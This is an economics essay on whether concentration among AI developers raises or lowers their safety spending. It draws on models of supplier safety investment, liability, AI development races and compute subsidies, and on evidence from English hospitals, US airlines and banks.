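*Monopoly*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Ellison, points out that a monopolist serves fewer people than a planner would, and that they tend to be the people who value the product most. Quality may therefore be too low for the monopolist's own customers but still fairly high compared with what a planner would choose for a wider public. If all customers are alike, the marginal and average customers want the same quality, so the monopolist chooses the right one.

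The prediction is firmer when the price is fixed. *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing* (Amir, Gama and Maret, 2019) shows that a monopolist facing a fixed price always provides too little quality. Better quality then raises revenue only by attracting new buyers, so the firm earns nothing from the benefit to its existing ones. A chatbot subscription that stays at the same price through several generations of models comes close to this case.

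A firm that sells several versions of a product has another reason to hold quality down. Mussa and Rosen's *Monopoly and Product Quality* shows that a monopolist makes its cheaper versions worse than a competitive market would, so that customers who can afford the best version don't buy a cheaper one. For an AI developer, this could mean weaker privacy protection for free users. This incentive matters less for training a model to refuse dangerous requests, because several tiers often share the same model.

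Crawford and colleagues tested the theory on American cable television, using almost 12,000 annual observations of local cable systems from 1997 to 2006. They measured the quality of a bundle by its channels, giving more weight to the expensive ones. Quality was 23 to 55 percent higher than would have been best for society, and prices were 33 to 74 percent higher. Satellite television caused the excess quality by offering larger bundles, which pushed the cable companies to keep up. When they removed satellite from their simulations, the excess essentially disappeared, and they concluded that cable monopolists without that rival would degrade quality.

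This supports part of the claim about concentration, since a strong rival at the top of the market made local monopolists offer more. But customers can't count a model's hidden faults before they subscribe, the way viewers can count cable channels. The cable companies also offered too much, which suggests that competition may lead companies to oversupply whatever customers can easily compare.

### A supplier that collects part of the benefit

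A developer's safety work also saves money for the companies that build on its model. Suppose better training would save those companies 10 million dollars in complaints and fines, and the developer could recover 40 percent of that, or 4 million dollars, through higher fees. If the training costs 6 million dollars, the developer won't do it, even though the developer and its customers would together be 4 million dollars better off.

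Tsoy modelled this problem with one provider and at least two competing downstream firms. One can picture travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents, through fines or lost reputation. The provider bears none of it directly and cares about safety only because a safer model commands a higher fee. The companies act in this order:

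1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms compete by deciding how much to produce.

The order matters because the provider has already spent its money when the bargaining starts and can't threaten to take the safety training back. The two sides therefore split what the firm gains from using the model. The provider's share equals its bargaining power, φ. If φ is 0.4, the provider gets 40 percent of the gain, including 40 percent of any gain from its own safety work.

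Tsoy measures safety investment in training examples. For each unit a firm sells, the accident cost that training can remove is

b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the number of examples from the provider and k is the number the firm adds. A larger b means costlier accidents, and a larger β means that training reduces them faster. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because general training suits a travel agency less well than training on its own bookings. If ρ is one half, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the firm's.

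Tsoy solves the model backwards, beginning with the firms. Each firm adds examples until the next one costs more than it saves, which gives it a target of

kₘ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here λ is the firm's cost per example, and A measures how strongly its profit depends on its costs. If the provider's work falls short of the target, the firm adds the difference, kₘ − n^ρ; otherwise it adds nothing. Until the provider reaches the target, its extra work only replaces work by the firms and doesn't make the final product safer.

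The provider foresees all this. It compares its share of the firms' savings with λₚ, its own cost per example. If m firms each pay a flat subscription and still add training of their own, it chooses

n = (mφρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ)).

If it goes beyond their target, so that the firms add nothing, it chooses

n = (mφρβbA/λₚ)^(1/(1+ρβ)).

While firms are still adding training, the first formula without φ gives the investment that would maximise the whole industry's profit. When ρ is one half, the exponent is 2, so a provider with 40 percent bargaining power collects only 16 percent of the examples that would maximise industry profit. The firms make up the shortfall with their own data, which wastes money but leaves the final product just as safe. The provider's underinvestment makes the product less safe only if the provider would otherwise have exceeded the firms' target.

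Both formulas rise with φ, which is a problem for the claim that concentration reduces safety spending. If market power means getting a larger share of the gains, a more powerful provider invests more in safety. In the 40 percent example, too, a provider that could recover more than 60 percent would have agreed to the training. Incomplete capture explains well why suppliers underinvest, but concentration among suppliers should reduce that underinvestment.

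The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to invest more in training, but they bargain one at a time, and no firm wants to pay alone for training that also benefits its rivals. The provider also invests less when it charges by the token than when it charges a flat subscription, because per-token fees raise the cost of every sale and leave the provider with a smaller share of the gain. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, so the per-token case, with its lower investment, is the more realistic one.

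Competition leads downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because a travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. If their products are similar enough, they invest more than would maximise profits and consumers' gains combined. On Tsoy's similarity scale from 0 to 1, this takes at least three firms at 0.8 and eight at 0.5. But that combined total leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so investing more than would maximise it isn't necessarily excessive.

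More competition also shrinks each firm's profits, which lowers its target. But more firms also give the provider more customers to charge for the same work. Total safety investment can therefore fall as firms enter a small industry and rise as they enter a large one.

### Would more providers help?

Tsoy considers a second provider only in an appendix, and finds that it doesn't change investment in safety. The second provider gives each firm a better fallback in bargaining, so fees fall. But the value of that fallback doesn't depend on how much the original provider invests, so it doesn't affect the investment decision. The result requires some cost of switching, because without it the providers would undercut each other until none earned anything from its customers, and the market would return to a single provider. The threat of a new entrant has much the same effect as an actual rival.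 Firms that rely on an open-weight model generally end up with less safety training, because no provider is adding safety work that benefits them all.

The simplest version of the appendix's sketch assigns firms to providers at random, so a provider with a safer model wins no extra customers. This rules out the main way competition is supposed to improve safety. The sketch also treats bargaining power as fixed, but if a new rival reduced a provider's share of the gains from its own safety work, the provider would invest less in it. The appendix therefore neither supports nor refutes the idea that more providers would make AI safer.

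### Audits, fines and subsidies

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for the safety of downstream products has no effect if firms already meet it. A higher minimum makes the firms invest more and never makes the provider invest less. An audit can instead hold the provider to a minimum. While the firms are still adding training of their own, a stricter audit shifts work from them to the provider, which saves money but leaves the product no safer. Safety rises once the required level exceeds the firms' own target. If either rule is too strict, firms may stop using the provider's model or the provider may leave the market.

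Fines work by making accidents more expensive. If β is 1, doubling the accident cost b raises the firms' target by 41 percent. A subsidy that halves the firms' cost per example, λ, has the same effect, because only the ratio of b to λ matters. Fines cut profits and may slow adoption, while subsidies need public money. If the firms add no training, a subsidy only makes a difference if it goes to the provider.

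Splitting existing liability between the provider and the firms doesn't affect safety, because the provider passes on its share through higher fees. Additional liability raises investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly reduces profits, and investment may fall with them.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled one general developer and one specialist that adapts the developer's model. They found that a weak rule covering only the specialist can make the product less safe, while suitable standards for both can leave both better off, because the rules commit each of them to do its part. Tsoy attributes the difference in results to Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's simpler formula for investment costs and to the absence of explicit downstream competition and bargaining in their model. When reasonable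 models give different answers about whether a rule helps or hurts, a regulator shouldn't rely heavily on either.

Tsoy's results also apply only to errors that more training data steadily reduces, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The model assumes perfect enforcement. It also assumes that AI lowers costs too little for any firm to drive its competitors out of business, which may not hold for long in industries where AI agents do much of the work. In the model, testing delays nothing and nobody gains by releasing first, so it can't be used to assess racing, on which the rival argument depends.

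### Harm that no customer pays for

Lock-in, marginal customers and incomplete capture all concern harm that somebody in the supply chain would pay to avoid. External harm, which falls on people outside the supply chain, is a separate problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. This applies to small companies as much as to large ones.

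A safeguard might cost 3 million dollars and prevent 1 million dollars of expected harm to customers and 20 million to strangers. A developer in a competitive market might recover the full million from its customers, and a monopolist perhaps half of it. Neither would recover the cost, so neither would adopt the safeguard. Breaking up the monopoly would double the private return on safety, but that return would still be 2 million dollars less than the cost. Amir and colleagues make a related point about farming, where a monopolist would ignore the damage its methods do to air and water. A competitive farmer would also ignore that damage.

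Liability can help, because it makes the developer pay for harm to strangers, but only up to what the developer can afford.

### Limited liability and firm size

*Limited liability* means that shareholders can lose the money they put into a company but not their other assets. If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, the victims bear the rest, so the owners have no financial reason to guard against that part.

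Suppose an accident that would cause 10 billion dollars of harm has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year, and courts would hold the developer responsible for all of it. A safeguard costing 20 million dollars a year would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by 50 million dollars. A start-up with 1 billion dollars of assets can lose only a tenth of the total, so it would not buy the safeguard, which would reduce its expected loss by only 5 million dollars. A developer with 100 billion dollars would have to pay in full, so the safeguard would save it the whole 50 million dollars, more than the safeguard costs.

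A larger developer has more to lose from an accident, so it should take more care. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. It could pay for a $100 billion accident, whereas ten companies with a tenth of its money could pay only about $13 billion each. Market power strengthens the incentive, because a dominant company expects larger future profits and would lose them if an accident shut it down. But even Anthropic could cover only about 13 percent of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

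A developer's cash can overstate how much it stands to lose. Anthropic has also promised to spend about 900 billion dollars, mostly on compute, and in a bankruptcy its suppliers would compete with the people it had harmed for its remaining assets. Owners of a company with such large obligations may prefer to take risks for growth, since they keep the gains and share the losses with creditors. A large company can also put a risky business into a thinly funded subsidiary, or count on a government rescue.

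Size is also different from market power. If a court could reach the assets of its huge advertising business, Google would have a reason to be careful even if hardly anybody used its AI models. A young developer could dominate the market for AI models while owning little that a court could take.

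## Why might fewer developers spend more on safety?

A developer that delays releasing an AI model to run more tests can lose customers to a rival, a risk that a monopolist largely avoids. The argument for fewer developers depends on this difference, which Tsoy's model does not include.

This kind of rivalry harms safety only if being first is worth a lot and safety work slows a developer down. If safer models sold better and took no longer to build, competition would push developers towards safety.

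### Racing with a small lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presented the first formal model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.3 has a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this assumes a disaster harms every team equally.

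Suppose two teams are racing, each knows the other's capabilities, one leads by 0.2, and the loser gets nothing. The trailing team considers losing as bad as a disaster, so it cuts its safety to zero. The leader can then set its safety level just under 0.2 and still win. The chance of disaster is about 80 percent, although the leader would have chosen full safety without a rival.

The outcome is better if the teams mind losing less. Armstrong and colleagues use *enmity* to mean how much a team minds losing to a rival. At an enmity of 1, as in the example, a rival's safe victory is worth nothing to the loser. At an enmity of one half, it is worth half as much as the loser's own safe victory would be, and the leader can raise its safety to 0.4. The trailing team would need a safety level below 0.2 to overtake the leader, which would not improve its expected payoff over letting the leader win.

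Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the typical lead. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. At full enmity, the average chance of disaster is zero with one team, 67 percent with two and 83 percent with five. The differences are smaller when skill matters more than cutting corners, because leads are then larger.

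In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams are also more dangerous when they know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is behind has little to lose by cutting corners, whereas a team that doesn't know its rank has more to lose because it may already be ahead. This result depends on the teams choosing their safety levels once, without being able to react to each other.

### A contest for a prize of 100

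In that model, the developer with the highest score wins the race, however small its lead. Economists more often use a contest, usually credited to Gordon Tullock, in which spending more improves a firm's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) applies this rule to AI developers, so each one's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total performance.

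Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100. If one spends *x* on speed and the other spends *y*, the first expects to earn

100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

Each firm keeps spending until another dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings. If it spends *x* and its rival spends *y*, this happens when 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. The firms are alike, so *x* equals *y*, and each spends 25. With *n* firms, each spends 100(*n* − 1)/*n*², for a total of 100(*n* − 1)/*n*.

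| Firms | Each firm's spending on speed | Total spending on speed | Each firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 | 11 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |

Total spending on speed approaches 100 as more firms join, and a second firm is enough to bring it halfway to that limit. Mergers that turned five firms into three would reduce it only from 80 to 67. A market with a handful of firms can therefore be highly concentrated and still have a race almost as intense as in a crowded one.

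Each firm spends less on speed as rivals enter, but its safety spending may rise or fall, depending on whether new firms bring their own money. Suppose each firm spends 25 on speed when there are two firms and 16 when there are five, and spends the rest of its budget on safety. If the firms split a fixed industry budget of 100 equally, each of two firms has 50 and spends 25 on safety, while each of five has 20 and spends 4. If every firm instead has its own budget of 30, safety spending per firm rises from 5 with two firms to 14 with five.

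### When firms share a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Firms believe that building AGI first would be enormously valuable, but careless development could cause a catastrophe. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

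When more firms divide the same industry resources, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. AGI therefore arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

The paper also identifies a critical number of firms below which a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. When there are more firms than that, they expect AGI to do them more harm than good but still race to build it. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026, an account from the policy school where two of the three economists work).

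For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, every firm would lose 150 in a catastrophe, and AGI has a 50% chance of causing one. The expected value of building it is 50 − 75 = −25, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. If a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose 75. If it joins the race, it has an even chance of winning, which adds 25 and cuts its expected loss to 50. Both firms therefore join, although both would be better off if neither did. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it, and why they might welcome a rule that applied to everyone.

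*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating the release of AGI as an investment that a firm can postpone. It describes a "suicide region" in which rivals release early even though doing so has a negative expected value.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Below the critical number of firms, the extra resources also make AGI safer, because firms that stand to gain from it use some of them to protect that gain. Above that number, more resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on compute could therefore reduce safety in a market with few developers and improve it in a market with many.

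Consolidation helps in this model because it leaves fewer firms, each with a larger budget. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting them so that they have "room to pursue both safety and new capability". The paper makes the weaker claim that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments.

The pool of chips and money for AI is closer to fixed over months than over years. Chip makers can't expand supply much in a few months, so when a newcomer buys chips, other developers get fewer. Over several years, a newcomer can bring in money that would otherwise have gone to another industry, as xAI did. Two developers might also attract less investment after merging than they did separately. The more newcomers enlarge the pool, the weaker the case for consolidation.

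### Developers with their own compute

More developers can mean more haste even when they don't share a fixed pool of compute. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each developer keeps all its compute when another enters. Each devotes 5 percent to safety and chooses how much of the rest to put toward making its models more capable. Going slower lowers the risk of catastrophe because safety knowledge accumulates in the meantime. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's future profits.

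Each developer weighs the danger of speed against its own losses only, which are a third of the industry's when there are three developers. It also gains from speed, because an earlier arrival improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. It accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard (the total risk added up over the whole period) by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

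Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of what the industry stands to earn. Gan uses three developers, an *r* of 0.25 percent, a *κ* of 7.5 percent and a *π* of one half, which gives a threshold of about 8.3 percent. The prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that. If a rule set the same pace for all developers to maximise their joint profits, the threshold would be only 0.25 percent.

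Gan calculates how long the industry would take to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field:

| Market | Compute used for capability research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pace for all developers | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 | 75% |
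| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 | 81% |

With a single developer, the formula gives the same result as the common rule, so the second developer causes most of the increase in risk here too.

These figures are poor evidence of how dangerous AI is. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that three developers would use half their compute for research. The table is more useful for showing how the pace changes with the number of rivals, given those inputs.

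The effect of concentration also depends on how adding a developer changes the danger. Gan assumes that, at any given pace, the industry is equally dangerous however many developers it has. If each developer instead adds its own full share of danger, the pressure from the prize peaks at three developers, and each may slow down as more enter. In the cases Gan calculated, total risk still rises as the number of developers grows from one to five.

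The two reasons for speed reinforce each other. If the prize no longer depended on speed, three developers would use 0.33 percent of their compute for capability research. If they still competed for the prize but each took into account all the losses its research caused the industry, they would use 3.1 percent. Making developers liable for these losses could therefore slow the race considerably without reducing the number of competitors.

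Raising safety spending reduces risk less than proportionally, because developers respond to safer conditions by going faster. When Gan raises every developer's safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of compute, three racing developers put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. Slowing down reduces risk far more in this model, but only because safety knowledge grows with time. If it didn't, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and there would be no reason to require it even through a common rule.

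One developer slowing down on its own achieves much less than a rule that applies to all developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if one developer credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals slow down a little if the prize is large compared with the other profits at stake, but speed up if it is small.

### Rivals who can see each other slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon expressed support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government forcing them.

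In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, and AI becomes dangerous only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. The maximum speed of development is 1. Each firm can speed up, slow down or pause at any time and can see what its rival does. A unit of progress raises a firm's own profit at the rate *α* and reduces its rival's at the rate *β*. The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which racing brings on a disaster that would end both firms' profits:

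- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. That expression is the extra profit growth they both get by racing.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is. That expression is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races.
- In between, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Each firm slows down if it expects the other to do the same.

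In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to go slowly together, but they may race because neither trusts the other to do the same.

Two firms can therefore restrain themselves without merging, so long as each can see what the other is doing and react. Restraint is harder when companies keep new models secret for a while, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information about rivals reduces safety, because teams in their model choose only once and can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model choose continuously, so each can reward its rival's restraint by holding back too.

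*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), directly compares two rivals with a monopolist. In its model, firms decide when to stop advancing for good, and stopping ends the danger. A monopolist stops when another month of progress would raise its profit by, say, 2 percent but carry a 2 percent chance of losing everything. Two rivals always advance at least as far as a monopolist would.

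How far two competing developers go beyond the point where a monopolist would stop depends on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped. If each learns immediately, the overshoot is limited, and it is zero when a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit by the same proportion however advanced the firm is. If each learns slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. This reasoning suggests that regulators could get much of the benefit of a monopoly by ensuring that developers can see each other's internal progress.

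Neither paper accounts for harm to the public. Firms slow down to protect their own profits, so they may agree on a pace that other people would find reckless.

### Cheaper compute for one developer

Jensen and colleagues studied a gentler way to reduce competition, which is to sell compute to one developer at a discount. In their model, developers divide compute between performance and safety, and better performance can make safety harder to achieve. The strength of that effect is θ. Two other numbers, α and β, measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. (They are unrelated to the *α* and *β* in Fudenberg and Koh's model.)

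When compute becomes more expensive for everyone, identical developers buy less of it for both purposes. This improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both one half, so the threshold is 1. If θ is 2, doubling all compute reduces the odds that a developer avoids disaster by 29 percent, so higher prices help. If θ is one half, doubling all compute raises those odds by 19 percent, so higher prices hurt. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. It could even be negative in markets where only safe products perform well, and Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example.

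A large enough discount on compute for one developer pushes the chance of disaster close to zero, provided that developer would lose something in a disaster. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it stops worrying about speed and uses its cheap compute for safety. A small discount can raise the chance of disaster, because the favoured developer still has rivals close behind and buys more performance. Favouring a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than the others often makes the outcome worse.

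Anthropic and OpenAI both have large contracts with several cloud companies, so neither has close to the advantage this result requires. Government help that gave one of them only part of that advantage might intensify the race, and the model does not justify it.

### The cost of another week of testing

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 17 billion dollars, or about 1.3 billion a week. If a new model would increase that by a tenth, Anthropic postpones or loses about 130 million dollars of revenue for each week it delays the release.

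If the company has no rivals and all its later models also slip by a week, it earns the same money a week later. If the new model would bring in $130 million a week for a year, or $6.8 billion in all, receiving that money a week late costs only about $13 million at 10 percent annual interest.

A company with rivals may lose the 130 million dollars permanently, because customers buy elsewhere that week. If 1 percent of its existing customers also leave for a year, it loses another 680 million, for a total of about 810 million.

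Suppose a serious accident would cost the company 100 billion dollars. The monopolist should run the extra week of tests if they reduce the probability of an accident by more than 0.013 percentage points. The company with rivals needs a reduction of more than 0.8 percentage points, about sixty times as much. Most of that difference comes from the assumption that 1 percent of customers leave, and that figure is a guess. The calculation also uses lost revenue instead of lost profit, although a developer that has to pay for its chips whether or not it uses them saves little by selling less.

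If customers can return as easily as they left, most would come back when the new model appeared, and the week would cost closer to 130 million dollars. Switching costs therefore support both sides of the debate, because they make it less urgent for a developer to fix faults for existing customers and more urgent to reach new customers before its competitors do.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that decide whether to release an AI model immediately or test it first. In a race to the bottom, both release immediately although they would earn more in total by waiting. This is more likely when the first firm to release keeps a larger share of the market, and when the two firms' technologies are so similar that if one is safe, the other probably is too. The sources of first-mover advantage in AI include switching costs, user data and the help that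 a good model gives in building the next one.

Rivalry can also make firms wait. A firm may prefer to let its competitor release first and learn from what goes wrong, especially if its own tests are unreliable. In this theoretical model, as the probability that an AI model is unsafe rises, competing firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long, compared with the timing that would maximize their joint profits. At still higher risk, firms would hold back whether they competed or cooperated. The harm from competition therefore depends on how dangerous firms believe their own AI models are.

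### A race in the laboratory

Direct evidence on how people behave in AI development races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online and had each play a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money.

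Each unsafe choice increased a player's own risk of a setback, which could wipe out everything a winner had earned. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. In the 60 percent treatment, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing all their earnings.

The data supported neither hypothesis the researchers had registered in advance. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

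The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. Among players who were level and had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the analysis, which was barely significant, and by less in another, which was not significant. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, each step behind was estimated to lower the odds of another unsafe choice.

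Unsafe development also earned more in every round, apart from any advantage in the race. It earned 2.4 units rather than 1 when the opponent played safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 when the opponent didn't. Some players may have chosen it for that reason alone. The experiment also didn't include harm to others, since a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

The experiment gives some support to the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals, which would matter as much for two developers as for ten. Its main limitation for the argument about concentration is that it always had two players, so it can't show whether people take more care when they have fewer rivals. Repeating it with one, three and five players would test that directly.

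### A developer with no rivals

A sole developer has no competitors to race, but it can still release a dangerous model because it doesn't pay for all the harm. Choi and colleagues begin with this case. Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion and be worth another $2 billion to consumers if it is safe. If it is unsafe, it would do $30 billion of harm, of which the developer would have to pay $5 billion.

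In the simplest version, where the developer can either release the model or abandon it, release is profitable if the chance that the model is unsafe is below

1/(1 + 5) ≈ 17 percent.

Counting everyone's gains and losses, release is worthwhile only below

3/(3 + 30) ≈ 9 percent.

At a risk of 12 percent, the monopolist releases a model that does more harm than good on average. Raising its liability from 5 to 10 billion dollars would make the two limits equal. Reducing competition would not help, because the monopolist already has no competitors.

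The 69-month pace in the safest row of Gan's table maximises the developers' own expected earnings, without counting benefits to consumers or harm to outsiders. A developer that owned the whole industry would choose that pace only if it would lose as much from a catastrophe as all the separate developers combined. It might also use its profits to build larger models sooner, as Vipra and Korinek warned.

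A sole developer may also face less scrutiny. When there are several developers, customers and journalists can compare their models and notice if one leaks data more often than the rest. They can't do this with a single developer, and a regulator may have to get much of its technical knowledge from the company it regulates.

A merger would also probably not leave any developer without rivals. If all the American developers combined, Chinese developers would still be only some months behind. In the contest for a prize of 100, going from five firms to two reduces total spending on speed from 80 to 50, which is still well above zero. The model by Armstrong and colleagues is more encouraging, since a leader that is several months ahead can use part of its lead for testing and still finish first. Whether it would do so depends on how secure it thinks its lead is, and a company with hundreds of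 billions of dollars in compute bills has reasons to hurry even when nobody is close behind.

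## What do other industries show about concentration and safety?

Nobody appears to have measured how frontier developers' safety work changes when rivals enter or leave. Economists have measured how safety changes with competition in older industries, where they can count deaths, accidents and false test results. More competition was associated with fewer deaths in English hospitals, where patients wanted good care. In vehicle inspections in New York and Chile, where drivers mostly wanted to pass, competition let more polluting cars through.

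### Hospitals competing for patients

Until 2006, English family doctors usually sent patients to the local hospital, which negotiated its prices with a public purchasing body. The government then gave patients a choice of five hospitals and fixed the price of almost every treatment. Hospitals could no longer compete on price, so they had to attract patients with better or more convenient care.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared about 160 hospitals in 2003 and 2007, before and after the reform. The reform covered the whole country, but it put more pressure on a Manchester hospital with several neighbours than on a rural hospital with none. After the reform, a 10 percent lower HHI went with a 2.46 percent lower death rate among heart-attack patients within 28 days of admission, or about a third of a percentage point from an average of 13.2 percent. Deaths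 from all causes showed a smaller effect in the same direction, and hospitals facing more competition didn't spend more. The same comparison for 2001 and 2003, both before the reform, showed no effect, so a long-standing difference between city and country hospitals is an unlikely explanation.

Ambulances take heart-attack patients to the nearest hospital, so hospitals were not competing for them. Gaynor and colleagues used these patients' death rate as a sign of how well the whole hospital worked. Competition for patients who could choose seems to have improved care for patients who couldn't, probably because the same managers, staff and equipment served both. An AI developer's work for one customer could benefit other people in the same way. If a bank insists on a model that follows instructions reliably, the training that achieves this may also protect people who have never dealt with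 the bank. But no such customer pays for a filter that blocks help with biological weapons.

Before the reform, by contrast, death rates were higher in areas with more competition. At the time, purchasers bargained mainly over price, volume and waiting times, so a hospital that saved money on care they couldn't observe could offer them a better deal. This simple comparison between areas is weaker evidence than the before-and-after one, but it fits the theory. Competition should raise quality if the government fixes a price above cost, but it could raise or lower it if the parties negotiate the price.

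A 2010 study of the English reform by Cooper and colleagues also found fewer heart-attack deaths where hospitals faced more competition. In the United States, the public insurer Medicare pays fixed prices too, and most of the American research that Gaynor and colleagues reviewed links concentration to more heart-attack deaths. One study of the Los Angeles area found the opposite, and another American study found no effect.

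### Profits as a reason for care

Competition can also affect safety through profits, which pay for maintenance, training and new equipment. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the following year was 7.4 percent lower, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise because accidents are rare. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline's more and less profitable years, so the link probably doesn't exist only because well-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer.

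Smaller airlines accounted for most of the effect, and Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents among the largest. Large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or inspectors may watch them more closely.

Rose measured profits, not concentration, so blaming competition for accidents also requires evidence that it lowers profits enough to affect safety. Accident rates in Rose's data didn't rise after the government opened the industry to competition in 1978. A later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. The riskiest airlines were those close to their profit target, perhaps because a small saving could decide whether they reached it. If AI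 developers behave the same way, safety is most at risk when a company is slightly short of the growth it has promised investors, whatever its market share.

Banking economists disagree about whether concentration makes banks safer or riskier. In 1990 Michael Keeley argued that competition had made American banks reckless by shrinking the future profits they would lose if they failed. Suppose a gamble has a 90 percent chance of earning a bank an extra 30 million dollars and a 10 percent chance of ruining it. Deposit insurance protects the depositors, so the owners mainly risk the bank's future profits. If those are worth 500 million dollars, the gamble costs the owners 50 million on average and earns them 27 million, so they refuse it. If competition has cut the future profits to 100 million, the expected cost is only 10 million and they accept. Keeley found that large banks with more market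 power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that those depositors thought them safer.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò replied in 2005 that this account leaves out the borrowers. Banks with few rivals charge more interest, and businesses with expensive debt have to take bigger risks to make a profit. More of the banks' loans then go bad, so concentration can make banks riskier. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo added in 2010 that the extra interest from good loans also helps banks absorb losses on bad ones. Because these effects oppose each other, the risk of bank failure can be lowest at some intermediate number of banks.

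Keeley's reasoning applies readily to a developer whose future profits an accident would destroy. Boyd and De Nicolò's reasoning applies only if the AI market has an equivalent of the borrower. This could be a downstream firm that pays so much for a model that it spends less on its own safeguards, but that is speculative.

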